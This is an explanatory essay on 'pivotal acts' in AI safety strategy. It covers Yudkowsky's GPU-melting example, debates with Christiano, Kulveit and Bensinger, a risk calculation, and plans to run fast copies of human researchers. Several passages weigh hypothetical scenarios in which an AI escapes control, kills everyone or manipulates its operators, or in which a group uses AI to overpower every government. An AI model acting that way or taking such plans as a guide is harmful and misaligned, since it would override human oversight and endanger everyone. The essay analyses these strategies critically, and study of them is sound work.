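# Pivotal acts in AI safety strategy, and the case for delaying catastrophe instead of trying to prevent it once and for all

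## What a pivotal act is and where the idea came from

A pivotal act is an action by one person, institution or AI that decisively improves humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, described the idea in 2015. In the usual version, a small group builds a very capable AI and uses it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky argues that humanity will not survive unless somebody does something like this. Critics think that attempting a pivotal act makes catastrophe more likely, and some would rather work on delaying catastrophe.

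Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. This definition is loose because it doesn't specify which people or which work, and some writers reserve the term for systems that are broad, competent and able to work unsupervised. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. According to the Oxford Martin School's summary of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares our position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas. Our fate might similarly come to depend more on what the machines do than on what we do.

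Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what its developers or users intend and to avoid harmful side effects. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, by the philosophers Dale and Saad, sets a higher standard, which is to match AI systems to an appropriate set of values. The standard is higher because an AI could faithfully follow terrible orders from its owners. That possibility matters a good deal if the owners plan to use the AI to change the world. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

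### A definition with a guard on it

Yudkowsky published his definition on Arbital, a website where he was writing background reading for people who wanted to work on alignment. Arbital's *Pivotal act* reserves the term for actions that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". Yudkowsky wanted the term to exclude the many good deeds that improve the next decade but have no effect in the very long run.

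He called it a "guarded" term because he expected people to stretch it, and he described how that would happen. Suppose a funder who worries about human extinction starts to offer grants for AI safety. Researchers apply with papers they know they can finish, on unemployed truck drivers, say, or on who is liable when a factory machine crushes a worker. When someone objects that this has little to do with extinction, the applicant replies that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile to each other, and that hostile countries will find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Each of these claims might be true. But the paper is still only one of countless small influences on world economic growth, and nobody should expect it to affect whether humanity survives.

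Building an AI so tightly confined that it can only produce machine-checked proofs of theorems chosen in advance would not be a pivotal act either, though it is a stronger candidate. It would advance mathematics, which alignment research uses, but the world would be in as much danger as before. Yudkowsky added that if somebody thought of a clever use for such proofs that put humanity on a direct path to safety, MIRI would make the machine a priority.

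His examples show how high he set the bar. Curing cancer, proving the Riemann Hypothesis, and making a billion dollars on the stock market do not count. Acts that might count include raising human intelligence well beyond that of the smartest people alive, running fast copies of human researchers, and using a limited AI to keep hostile superintelligences from arising. He treats a unified world government with a powerful system for monitoring dangerous technologies as only a borderline case.

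Until November 2021, the word "pivotal" also covered events that destroy the world. An AI that wiped out humanity counted as a pivotal event because it settled the outcome as firmly as a rescue would. Most people who used the word in conversation meant only the rescues, so the double meaning caused confusion. For example, how hard pivotal acts tend to be depends heavily on whether they include ways of killing everyone, which look far easier. On 16 November, after checking with Yudkowsky, an editor rewrote the entry so that "pivotal act" refers only to good events, "existential catastrophe" to bad ones, and "astronomically significant event" to both.

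Under the cleaner usage, an action must turn out well to count as a pivotal act, so nobody can be sure of having performed one until its effects are known. A group can intend to perform one, misjudge its AI, and cause the catastrophe it meant to prevent. Much of the criticism of pivotal acts is criticism of the intention to perform them.

### The deck of cards

Arbital also illustrates the idea with a deck of cards. Yudkowsky was answering a common argument that companies will build voice assistants rather than general AI because that's what most consumers want. He replied that building voice assistants doesn't prevent anybody from building general AI later. He pictured a dealer working through a deck in which most cards are ordinary systems, such as chess or trading programs. A few are aces, which represent superintelligences, red for the good ones and black for the disastrous ones. The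 dealer continues until he turns up an ace or some other card that stops the dealing.

A joker that permanently prevented any ace from appearing would be astronomically significant, but not necessarily good, because it would also rule out the red aces. A card that raised the share of red among the remaining aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, even though the dealing continued. He did not count a card as pivotal if it slowed the deal by 1%, added or removed a non-ace, or raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%. He thought the last of these was highly desirable but didn't change the nature of the game.

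The illustration doesn't specify where between one and eighty percentage points an act becomes pivotal. Calling an act pivotal also doesn't settle whether to work on it. A project that would add eighty points but has a 1% chance of succeeding has an expected gain of 0.8 points, slightly less than that of the modest card that certainly adds one, even on the generous assumption that the project does no harm if it fails. Yudkowsky granted that solid numbers for each intervention would make the qualitative category unnecessary, but he thought it unlikely that anyone would have them.

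The illustration also applies to delay. Dealing the cards more slowly doesn't change any of them, so in this picture extra time is useful to the extent that someone uses it to change what is left in the deck, for instance by finding out how to turn black aces red. But a 1% slowdown is a weak example of delay, and the illustration doesn't address a thirty-year pause in the deal while people study the remaining cards. Someone could accept everything Yudkowsky said about the deck and still think such a pause is the best option available.

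### Why someone would have to act

Yudkowsky gave a compact version of the argument on 5 September 2021, in an online conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo that MIRI later published. As Ngo and Yudkowsky left it, the reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Once AGI exists, developers will be able to scale it up to a level at which, unless they have solved alignment, it kills everyone.
2. Several groups will be able to build it. In the best case there will be a period of three months to two years in which only a very few have it, few enough that all of them could decide to hold back.
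3. A careful group that holds back does nothing to stop a careless one that comes later.
4. So within that period someone has to change the situation for every group at once.
5. People know of no way to do this with present means, so whoever does it will need an AGI of their own, aligned well enough to carry out one powerful act without killing everyone.

His example of the scale he had in mind was melting all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI, though he insisted that he had no plan to do this.

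A reader who rejects the opening premise has no reason to follow the rest of the argument, and many researchers do reject it, or at least think alignment is more tractable than Yudkowsky does. Ngo took the milder position in the conversation. If the danger is real, the argument is right that one group's caution doesn't make everyone safe, and that somebody has to close that gap. The final step is weaker. Yudkowsky based it on his failure to find a sufficient act that unaided humans could perform, and someone could still think of one. He added that no sufficient act was politically acceptable at the time, including his own candidates. Public opposition can block a treaty, which needs the consent of many governments, much more easily than it can block a small group with an overwhelmingly powerful machine, so people looking for a feasible act drift towards ones that need nobody's permission.

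Ngo suggested a gentler act: using AI to make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky answered that this would take an AI that writes AI code and models human psychology in great detail, and he thought both tasks were more dangerous than engineering microscopic machines. Ngo then asked whether an AI might understand the world far better than people do and still be much less inclined to pursue goals in it. Yudkowsky doubted that such understanding could be separated so easily from the pursuit of goals. He compared this to a system that is very good at driving red cars, which will also be able to drive blue ones whether or not its builders wanted that. He did allow that if proving one theorem slightly beyond human reach were somehow enough to save the world, a shallow system with a huge memory for proof patterns might do it safely.

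The disagreement is about whether any task is both small enough for a fairly safe AI to do and large enough to matter. Yudkowsky had already put this question at the centre of his work on limited AI. He pointed out on Arbital that a system nobody could use for anything pivotal is trivial to make safe, and gave as examples Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it.

The argument also requires something close to what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that this depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not do so today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it. An AI that destroyed itself along with civilisation would never have had such an advantage. A group that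 wants to stop every rival project does need one, at least where AI is concerned, and has to keep it for as long as the rivals keep trying. This helps explain why Yudkowsky thought only an AGI would be enough. It is also why the proposal alarms people, since a group that can stop every AI laboratory on Earth could probably impose its will in other areas too.

### From a sovereign to a task

Before MIRI turned to pivotal acts, when it was called the Singularity Institute, its stated aim was to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", in which machines smart enough to improve themselves far surpass human intelligence. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues took that idea from the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed it in 1965. The hope in those years was to build what Bostrom calls a "sovereign",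 an AI that acts on its own in pursuit of good long-term outcomes. If it was built correctly, it would handle the remaining problems itself.

By about 2015 Yudkowsky had come to think that a sovereign might be impossibly hard to get right. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes the alternative, which Bostrom calls a "genie": an AI that carries out orders of limited scope, each of which it can finish with bounded effort. It can ask its users questions before and during a task, and needs only as much power as the task requires. Its builders have to specify what counts as doing that task safely, but can leave the whole of human value for later. Yudkowsky thought this might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult" and still leave the AI powerful enough for a pivotal act.

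In the discussion below the entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that a machine that must consult people on every longer-term decision would be at a crushing disadvantage, and that one that predicted their instructions would be nearly as safe. Yudkowsky himself raised a different problem. The users of a task AGI face temptation for as long as they can give it orders, whereas the makers of a sovereign face it mainly while they are building it, before they hold any special power.

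The larger strategy took shape in MIRI's appeals to donors. In the more optimistic scenarios that MIRI (2016) described that September, a research community would first come together around a sound understanding of the problem, and AI researchers would move towards some minimal agreement on best practices. A year later MIRI (2017) went much further and reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. Humanity needs a stable period to work out, without hurry, what that future should be. To reach it, humanity must first end the "acute risk period", when some actor could build an AI that destroys humanity and nothing reliably stops it. Ending that period takes a new technology, and MIRI expected AGI to be the first that could do it. So it envisaged a project with a clear lead, strong security and trustworthy leadership that would build a "minimal aligned AGI", with only the capabilities it needed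 for this purpose, and use it for a small number of concrete scientific and engineering tasks. MIRI did not believe that any existing project met these conditions.

That chain of reasoning does not use the phrase "pivotal act", but the step that ends the acute risk period is one. Some readers took the whole chain for MIRI's own plan. A follow-up post, *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, explained that MIRI had described what it would be least surprised to see in a world where things went well, and that it was not trying to develop AGI. The post also corrected a misreading of "minimal", saying that developers should both over-engineer the system for safety and keep its capabilities low. A commenter complained that MIRI had never properly explained why it moved from one stage (build a sovereign) to two (build a task AGI, then a sovereign).

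For some years, few people outside MIRI's circle used the term. That changed when MIRI published the 2021 conversations. MIRI was at a low point and described itself as regrouping, in search of plans that might "yet have a shot at working". Readers who had never read Arbital met "pivotal act" in the middle of heated arguments and guessed at its meaning.

### Stretching the term, and buying time

Raymond Arnold, who writes on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place, complained in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022) that people had picked the term up from context without reading the definition. Arnold objected in particular to people applying it to anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* (Mayer, 2023) found that many readers made the opposite mistake and read the term too narrowly, equating it with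 a dystopian plan to take over the world with AGI.

One commenter replied to Arnold that a delay can be pivotal if it comes with some means of turning the extra years into a lasting good outcome. For example, a six-year delay is enough if a second plan is sure to succeed provided that humanity survives six years after the first AGI. Another said he usually had this kind of pivotal act in mind, with AGI held off for ten years and alignment solved in the meantime. Arnold agreed that the combination was what mattered, and said the people he had in mind were leaving out the plan for using the extra time.

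A more basic objection came from a commenter who wanted to retire the term. He argued that engineers make a nuclear power plant safe by adding layers of defence at many points, so that a failure in one place doesn't spread, and not through one heroic intervention. He thought talk of pivotal acts steers people away from such work. A defender of the term answered that AGI is new and that we can't determine what it will do from general rules about complex systems. That is true, but AGI's novelty is also a poor reason to be confident that a single act would work. Arnold thought people who dislike the idea should stop using the term rather than dilute it. He also thought the term captured a point that vaguer plans miss, which is that humanity has to get out of the acute risk period somehow, and many helpful-sounding measures together may not achieve that.

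Prevention means trying to remove a danger permanently, while delay means trying to make a catastrophe come later, or be less likely in each year, without claiming to have removed the danger. Many pivotal acts fit poorly under prevention, though it would be natural to class them there and their critics' proposals under delay. Yudkowsky listed preventing hostile superintelligences as a candidate pivotal act, but added that in the nice case this would work "only temporarily". MIRI's stable period is time for further work. The fast copies of human researchers would still have to solve alignment, and might fail.

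If both sides are largely trying to buy time, they must disagree about something else. One disagreement is whether a single act has to end the danger from every rival at once, or whether many smaller measures can reduce the risk enough. They also disagree about reversibility and who gets to act, which both matter more under deep uncertainty, when people cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes. For example, a treaty that halts dangerous AI work for ten years and a machine that disables every rival laboratory for ten years would each buy a decade if they worked. Many governments would have to agree to the treaty, and any of them might cheat or withdraw, but they could revise it if it turned out to be a mistake. The machine's owners could act without anyone else's agreement, and if they had misjudged its alignment, there might be no one left to correct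 them.

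## Destroying the world's AI chips

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is using an AI to find and destroy every GPU in the world. A group that did this and kept anyone from making more would stop rival projects. He chose the example to illustrate the scale of a pivotal act. In a 2021 exchange with Ngo, he said he had another act in mind that would be easier to align an AI to perform, but he didn't say what it was.

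In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, Yudkowsky called burning all GPUs a "mild overestimate" of what somebody would have to do. He overestimated on purpose, so that he could assure shocked listeners that he didn't advocate it. He couldn't say this if destroying the chips were the least demanding act that would work, because it would then also be the correct one.

He also uses the example to test alignment proposals. When somebody offers a method for making AI safe, he asks how it would help to align a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. He finds that usually either the system couldn't do anything that large, or it could but the method wouldn't make it safe. This is a good question, but by his own account the bar is too high, so a method that fails his test might still be adequate for a smaller act that would be sufficient. He hasn't disclosed the act he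 prefers, so nobody else can check how mild the overestimate is.

### What the AI would have to do, and not do

Destroying the chips once would not be enough. In an online discussion in 2021, Yudkowsky did not count destroying all the world's chip factories as pivotal, because within a generation people would rebuild them or find algorithms good enough to run AGI on old hardware. He did count an AI that melts the GPU farms and then keeps anyone from building a system with more than one networked GPU, since that would suspend AGI development until somebody chose to allow it to resume.

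A commenter thought this standard was too strict. He argued that if AI was going to kill everyone in six months to two years, a ten-year halt would give researchers five to twenty times as long to solve alignment, and would certainly be pivotal. The stricter standard makes more sense if nobody knows how long alignment will take, because a ban that its enforcers can hold for as long as necessary doesn't require guessing how many years that will be.

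To enforce such a ban, the AI would have to search the whole planet, including hidden sites, and distinguish the forbidden chips from the processors that run hospitals and power grids. Other commenters doubted that this distinction would last. Ordinary processors can do much of the same work, and people can spread a large computation over many small computers. Chip designers would also study what the AI was looking for and try to make AI chips that it would mistake for permitted ones. One reply was that a group with such a capable AI could take further steps to maintain the ban. It probably could, but each step would destroy more of the equipment that the economy runs on and leave more to the AI's judgement. One commenter described a curve that runs from destroying no computers and gaining no time to destroying all of them, which would suspend AGI indefinitely and ruin the economy.

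The AI would also have to avoid injuring people or wrecking vital infrastructure while operating everywhere at once, take no more resources than the job required, stop when its operators told it to, and presumably spare the chips it was running on. Yudkowsky considers operating in such an open environment a huge alignment problem in itself, which is why he thinks other pivotal acts would be easier.

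He also granted that builders who had solved all this could probably make the machinery melt other things with little extra effort, or credibly threaten to. Only the orders given to the AI and the self-restraint of the people giving them would limit the machinery to chips.

Someone else in the discussion expected the nearest authority to arrest the team and confiscate the AI as soon as the chips melted. Yudkowsky couldn't imagine the owners of the big laboratories, or their governments, knowingly going along with any deliberate pivotal act. The least implausible route he could offer was for Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, to make an emergency pact with the government of Singapore. The questioner replied that larger powers would be strongly tempted to take the AI from a small state that had just destroyed so much of other people's property. Yudkowsky thought this political problem looked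 much less impossible than alignment, but he said he did not know how to solve it.

### Is there really no weaker act?

Given these difficulties, it would be very useful to find a weak pivotal act, one that an AI too limited to be dangerous could carry out and that would still stop every dangerous AI. Yudkowsky claims in *AGI Ruin* that "there are no pivotal weak acts."

Yudkowsky expects five other groups to be able to destroy the world within two years of the leading group. He has already argued to Ngo that people can't stop them all with present means, and he now adds that the other groups don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as those who would stop them. The AI must therefore contribute thinking that its users could not have done and were not close to doing. He argues that its builders have to make such a system safe, as the design of a nuclear core has to keep the reaction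 in check, because a system that can think that well about changing the world is no longer weak enough to be safe without this.

Practice doesn't solve the problem either. Developers usually train a system by letting it fail, perhaps millions of times, where mistakes do little harm. An AI couldn't make a thousand failed attempts at burning all the GPUs, because people would notice. So it would have to learn on small, safe tasks and then behave well on an enormous and dangerous one it had never tried.

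For contrast, he described the sort of act people find acceptable, such as letting GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter to improve public debate. He thought this would be cool but wouldn't prevent Facebook's AI laboratory, his usual example of a careless competitor, from destroying the world six months later.

Yudkowsky said that nobody had found a weak act despite looking for one. How much this proves depends on how good the search was. Suppose you start with even odds that a weak act exists, and you think the search had a one in three chance of finding it if it does. After the search fails, the chance that one exists is still 40%. To get down to 5%, you would have to think the search had about a 95% chance of succeeding. That is too high for a small community working for a few years on a question that mixes engineering with world politics. People who found such an act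 might also keep quiet about it, as Yudkowsky does about his own candidate.

Yudkowsky also argues that stopping every other AGI takes a lot of power, and that nothing with that much power is weak enough to be safe. This is a better argument than the failed search, but a powerful act doesn't necessarily require a powerful AI. When a government shuts down an illegal factory, most of the power comes from the police and the courts, and very little from the computer program that found the address. Similarly, a limited AI might supply one missing piece of an act while states supplied most of the force. He could reply that nobody has identified the missing piece, and that states which disagree would still resist. Both points are fair, but they concern what governments would do in circumstances that haven't arisen yet, and they don't follow from the nature of intelligence.

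Christiano made a related complaint in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), his response to *AGI Ruin*. He wrote that finding faults in particular versions of a line of research isn't enough to show that it won't work, because future researchers can choose the details. He thinks Yudkowsky is suitably open-minded about the tricks that future AIs might discover, but much less so about what future people might discover. Christiano was writing about research projects, such as attempts to understand how AI systems work internally, but the complaint applies just as well to weak acts.

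He also thinks Yudkowsky is wrong about how AI will come to do very difficult engineering. He expects developers to train systems on smaller tasks with quick feedback, then combine them in large collaborations that at first include many people. If he's right, no single system has to go straight from safe practice to an enormous task. This doesn't show that a weak act exists, because a large collaboration of AIs could be dangerous even if each member is harmless.

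So Yudkowsky has good reason to distrust any particular weak act proposed, and to avoid building a strategy around finding one, but not to be certain that none exists. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) quotes the passage with approval but draws a different lesson, treating the danger of strong acts as a reason why no group should attempt one alone.

### Many helpful systems and no decisive act

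Even if Yudkowsky is right that no weak pivotal act exists, several weak measures might together do what none could do alone. Christiano proposed something similar. He called the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided, and argued that aligned AI systems can shorten the period of risk without any particular act being decisive.

One way is to speed up alignment research. Christiano expects AI systems to be useful for generating ideas, spotting problems and suggesting changes well before they are catastrophically dangerous. He thinks that by the time they can double the pace of AI research overall, they should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. Yudkowsky thinks that an AI able to do this work would already be among the most dangerous kinds. Christiano concedes that faster research doesn't eliminate the problem, and the same systems would also bring more dangerous AI closer.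 Their help is most valuable if it speeds up safety work more than everything else.

Aligned systems could also demonstrate the danger convincingly, which might persuade governments and companies to take steps they now reject. But Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that the world might respond to a clear danger in a totally unproductive way, and says that COVID lowered his confidence.

The remaining way is to use up what he calls the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. He means opportunities open to the first system capable of exploiting them. For example, if aligned systems have already fixed the world's insecure software and made the easy profits in financial markets, a hostile system that arrives later will have fewer computers to break into and less money to collect.

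A commenter replied that some opportunities can't be used up in any acceptable way. For example, aligned AI can't remove the opportunity to release a plague by releasing one first. It would have to build defences, and if attacking is much easier than defending, the only protection may be to keep equally capable hostile systems from existing. The commenter suspected that this was the main disagreement between people who favour pivotal acts and people who favour reducing risk gradually. It does seem important, because Christiano's approach works best if good systems can keep up with bad ones, and nobody knows yet how far that will be true.

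Christiano also objected that many of the acts Yudkowsky discusses require a laboratory to gain overwhelming force and then use it for a fairly limited policy, such as restricting powerful computers. The same force would let the laboratory dictate a new world order, and existing states would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. He wrote that preferring this route to ordinary political influence takes extreme confidence about the details of policy, and he doesn't think Yudkowsky knows enough about government to have it.

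He grants that a political agreement to restrict computing would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he thinks its probability is still much higher than Yudkowsky's overall estimate of our chances of survival. This is a strong reply to anyone who dismisses treaties as unrealistic while proposing that a company secretly overpower every government on Earth with an AI that nobody knows how to align. It is a weaker reply to someone who expects the treaty to fail even after governments have signed it, since the treaty would then be no better than an AI plan that fails.

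Different wording might ease some of the disagreement. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests talking about an "AI defense system" against unaligned AI instead of a pivotal act, since this leaves open what form the defence takes. The system would still need to include a sufficiently capable aligned AI. The review also connects the GPU example to an approach to alignment in which the AI remains open to correction by its operators, and expresses more hope for an AI that learns human values and acts on them. It would be less natural to picture the second kind of AI carrying out one huge order and then waiting for the next.

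### A key for a lock

The researcher Jan Kulveit and Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued about the pivotal-act framing in the comments under Critch's post. Kulveit said it narrows people's attention to sudden, powerful interventions. As he understood the definition, it ruled out asking what process would have an 80% chance of getting 20% of AI developers per year to take safety seriously, or which small shifts would together move the whole situation to a better equilibrium.

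This reading of the definition is a little too strict. A process that reached a fifth of developers each year would reach most of them within five years, and that might raise the chance of survival enough to meet Arbital's definition. But Kulveit was mainly complaining about what people do in practice. Someone looking for the one act that saves the world is unlikely to spend much time on a programme that gradually changes developers' attitudes.

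Kulveit traced the disagreement to assumptions about continuity. *Continuity assumptions* describes a "Discrete World" in which systems are either weak or strong, acts are either weak or pivotal, and lessons from one side usually don't carry over to the other. If you think the world is like that, small improvements look pointless. In the comments he added that people who think doom is very likely may favour acts that make the outcome more variable, since they have little to lose. Somewhat more optimistic people will be much less keen, particularly if nobody can say what the act would do.

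Bensinger agreed with this in general but denied that it described pivotal acts. He said a pivotal act is "a very specific key" for a very specific lock, not a desperate gamble, because a good outcome requires many particular things to go right. His argument for sudden action came from his view of AGI, not from a belief that the world is full of sudden jumps. He thinks AGI will be a new invention, and that general intelligence is powerful because the same mental skills apply to physics, chemistry and biology. If that makes AGI a sudden and enormous danger, people will have to act fast.

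Kulveit wasn't satisfied. He suspected that a shared intuition lay behind three parts of the MIRI view and influenced which arguments people found: a sudden leap in AI, jumps in the abilities of individual systems, and hope concentrated in a sudden rescue. Bensinger has the stronger argument in this exchange, since the need for speed does follow if the danger arrives as he expects. But that doesn't settle whether it will arrive that way, and both men were reasoning about systems that no one had yet built.

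Bensinger and Kulveit disagreed less about what to do. Bensinger was glad to have people discuss gradual processes, and objected only to shunning those who think a pivotal act is necessary. He argued that even someone who sees just a 10% chance that humanity will need one should want people to be able to think about it openly. Kulveit gave a 2–5% chance that a deliberately planned pivotal act would be the solution. Bensinger gave the same range for the chance that a gradual process would be what saves the future, if anything does.

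### When a risky act is worth attempting

A simple calculation shows why people with such different expectations judge the same act so differently. Let *p* be the chance that humanity survives if nobody attempts the act. Suppose that an attempt succeeds with chance *s*, in which case humanity survives, and kills everyone with chance *f*. Otherwise it changes nothing. Then the chance of survival with the attempt is

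*s* + (1 − *s* − *f*)*p*

Subtracting *p* gives the gain from trying, which is *s*(1 − *p*) − *fp*. The first term is the chance that the attempt succeeds when humanity would otherwise have died, and the second is the chance that it ends in disaster when humanity would otherwise have lived. The attempt helps only if the first term is larger.

Suppose an act has a 10% chance of success and a 40% chance of killing everyone, and otherwise leaves humanity's odds unchanged. A pessimist who puts humanity's chance of survival without the act at 5% would calculate that attempting it raises the chance to 12.5%, while an optimist who starts from 60% would calculate that it lowers the chance to 40%. The break-even point is *s*/(*s* + *f*), where *s* is the chance of success and *f* is the chance of killing everyone, which here gives 20%. The two could disagree about the attempt without either being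 reckless or timid, even if they agreed completely about how the AI works. But if the pessimist controls the AI, the optimist has to live with a decision that, by the optimist's estimate, cuts humanity's chance of survival by a third.

In these terms, Bensinger's claim about the key is that *p* is very low without a pivotal act, and that the right act would have a much better ratio of *s* to *f* than a random drastic one. The second part matters because it would separate the right act from a gamble. But a group with the wrong key may be just as confident as one with the right key.

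The calculation favors the act in at least two ways. It assumes that a failed attempt does no harm unless it kills everyone, and that success guarantees survival. But destroying GPUs would only give people more time. If they then had an even chance of using that time to solve alignment, the act in the example would raise the pessimist's chance of survival from 5% to 7.5% instead of 12.5%, and the break-even point would fall from 20% to 10%.

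The three numbers are also connected. Somebody who thinks that *p* is low because alignment is extremely hard should also expect an attempt to go badly, since it relies on an aligned AI. If *p* stays at 5% but *s* falls to 2% and *f* rises to 90%, the attempt reduces the chance of survival to 2.4%. Pessimism about alignment is therefore not automatically a reason to attempt the act. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept a powerful AGI that performed a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thought that existing methods were nowhere near meeting that standard.

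## Running fast copies of human researchers

The best-known alternative to melting GPUs also comes from Arbital. In it, a limited AI builds a device that scans human brains and runs accurate computer copies of them. Its operators scan about fifty researchers, run the copies at 10,000 times human speed, and have them solve alignment. This plan destroys nobody's property, and rival laboratories may not notice it.

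The AI in this example is excellent at designing molecular machinery but knows little about people. Yudkowsky considers it dangerous for an AI to model human minds in detail, so its builders have kept it from doing so. It therefore has to work out how to copy a brain without running whole human brains as tests. The restriction is awkward because the first full test of the device will be on one of the researchers.

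At that speed, each copy gets 10,000 years of thought per calendar year, and the fifty together get 500,000 researcher-years. A government could in principle get the same total by hiring half a million people for a year, but none of them would have more than a year to build one idea on another. A copy could spend a decade on an approach, find that it was wrong and start again within nine hours of outside time. If the leading group has between three months and two years before careless rivals catch up, as Yudkowsky supposed, each copy has between 2,500 and 20,000 years to work.

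However, only the copies' thinking speeds up. A copy that orders a week-long laboratory experiment will wait about 190 subjective years for the result, and ordinary computers will seem 10,000 times slower. The plan therefore works best if alignment is mostly theoretical, and much less well if researchers have to train large AI systems and see what they do.

Yudkowsky counts the act as pivotal because it changes what the outcome depends on, although it settles nothing by itself. The device gives the fifty researchers practically unlimited time to check their work, when they would otherwise be racing at the same speed as everyone else. They would also be the only uploaded researchers in the world, whereas a theorem-proving machine would be one of many contributions to mathematics. This is the event he had in mind for the card in his deck that turns most of the remaining aces red.

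### Copies that keep watch

Bensinger suggested a more active version in his argument with Kulveit, in which thousands of very fast copies of the best available thinkers would monitor AGI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. He preferred this to melting GPUs because it was more targeted and would not destroy property on a huge scale.

Bensinger's version covers a case that Arbital's doesn't, in which the copies need more outside time than their rivals will give them. But it also makes the research institute more like an intelligence agency. Bensinger didn't specify what a local intervention would involve, and it could be anything from calling a regulator to breaking into a laboratory's computers. The copies have no bodies, so they would need either governments willing to act on their advice or machines of their own. They would also have to decide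 repeatedly which projects were dangerous. A mistake would do much less damage than melting the wrong chips, but a laboratory they shut down by mistake might have nobody to appeal to.

### Deadlines inside the project

In an October 2024 LessWrong post, Thomas Cederborg argued that stopping every rival still might not give the copies much time. He studies what would happen if a project succeeded in giving an AI the goal the project intended. The post was first called *A Pivotal Act AI might not buy a lot of time*, but he later changed the title because "pivotal" implied that launching the AI in his story was good, and he wanted to leave that open.

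His assumptions are generous. A group of people who have enhanced their own intelligence launches a limited AI, which uploads them, removes the threat from all competing projects permanently and keeps everyone calm and sane. It also guarantees that the next AI they build will pursue exactly the goal they give it. A majority can vote to launch a sovereign, and can also take away members' votes in case an enhancement has gone wrong. The group already has a popular design for the sovereign. Nobody knows of any serious fault in it, and the plan is to study it for a long time. Then:

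1. The members with the newest enhancement, which the group tried on only a quarter of its people as a precaution, realise that it has changed their values.
2. The others could discover this at any time and take away their votes. If the enhancements continue, the next generation will probably have different values again.
3. The newest members can therefore influence the sovereign only if the group launches it soon.
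4. They compare the risk of an undiscovered fault in the design with the risk of losing control to people who don't share their values, and they may decide to hurry.
5. They are the most capable people in the group, probably very persuasive, and they have good arguments. They can warn that the limited AI might be manipulating everyone, or that further enhancement might secretly change people's values, which in this story is true.
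6. The majority votes to launch, and the sovereign faithfully pursues a goal that nobody has properly examined.

The group's intelligence might not stop it from giving an AI a goal with harmful effects. Cederborg compares giving an AI a goal to putting a man on the moon, and foreseeing the goal's effects to predicting what the moon landing would do to society. People selected for one skill may lack the other. He also found a fault in one version of coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. That version, based on a kind of parliament, gives extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake. By his account, the fault had gone unnoticed for over a decade.

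He admits that each detail makes his story less likely. He tells it only to show that such a path exists, not that such paths are common. He also gives a simpler version that needs no secret changes. In it, ordinary people control the limited AI, and launching a sovereign takes a two-thirds vote. The supporters of one design have enough votes now, but their share falls each year, so they have a reason to launch while they still can, even with no rival.

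The group could adopt a rule against launching anything for a thousand years of its own time. If the limited AI enforced the rule and no majority could repeal it, nobody would gain by hurrying, but the group would be stuck with the rule even if it found an excellent reason to act sooner. Guaranteeing everyone's vote would also reduce the pressure, but it would protect members whose enhancement really had gone wrong. Somebody would have to settle these questions before the scanning started, because once the copies are running at Arbital's speed, a power struggle that lasts five years for them will be over in less than four and a half hours, before most outsiders have heard about it.

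### Who controls the copies

The owner of the computers can pause the copies, duplicate the agreeable ones and delete the rest. The researchers may have consented to this before the scan, but a copy could reasonably change its mind after a few centuries. If the copies control their own computers, a small group of people can outthink everyone else and nobody can switch them off. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an EA Forum post, describes an uploaded person as very powerful and disconnected from humanity, but also as an aligned or mostly aligned AGI "in a sense". A copy would be aligned to the extent that it keeps human values, but those would be one person's values, in circumstances no human has experienced.

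Operators could limit the danger by letting the copies send out only text. That might be enough for the fifty researchers, who need to deliver a solution, but Bensinger's watchers also need some way to intervene. If each copy wrote one twenty-page paper per year of its own time, the group would produce ten million pages per calendar year. One person would need about 550 years to read them at fifty pages a day, so in practice outsiders would see what the copies selected for them.

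A computer can check a mathematical proof, however long it took to find, but not whether the theorem captures what people mean by a safe AI. Separate teams of copies could catch some mistakes by reviewing each other's work without communicating, but all the copies would have been made with the same scanner and might share errors it introduced.

### How near brain emulation is

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reserves "emulation" for a model that behaves like a brain because it reproduces the same internal causes. A simulation only has to match the behaviour. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary may imitate the writer well, but it will probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary. A copied researcher who was only a simulation might similarly sound fluent but be useless for research.

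Nobody is close to meeting this standard. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams for worms and fruit flies, but the largest piece of human brain they have mapped in comparable detail is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. They have fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in that piece. Recording activity is harder still. No one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and in the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, the most anyone has recorded at once is roughly half. Zanichelli and colleagues regard the lack of such data as a more fundamental limit than computing power.

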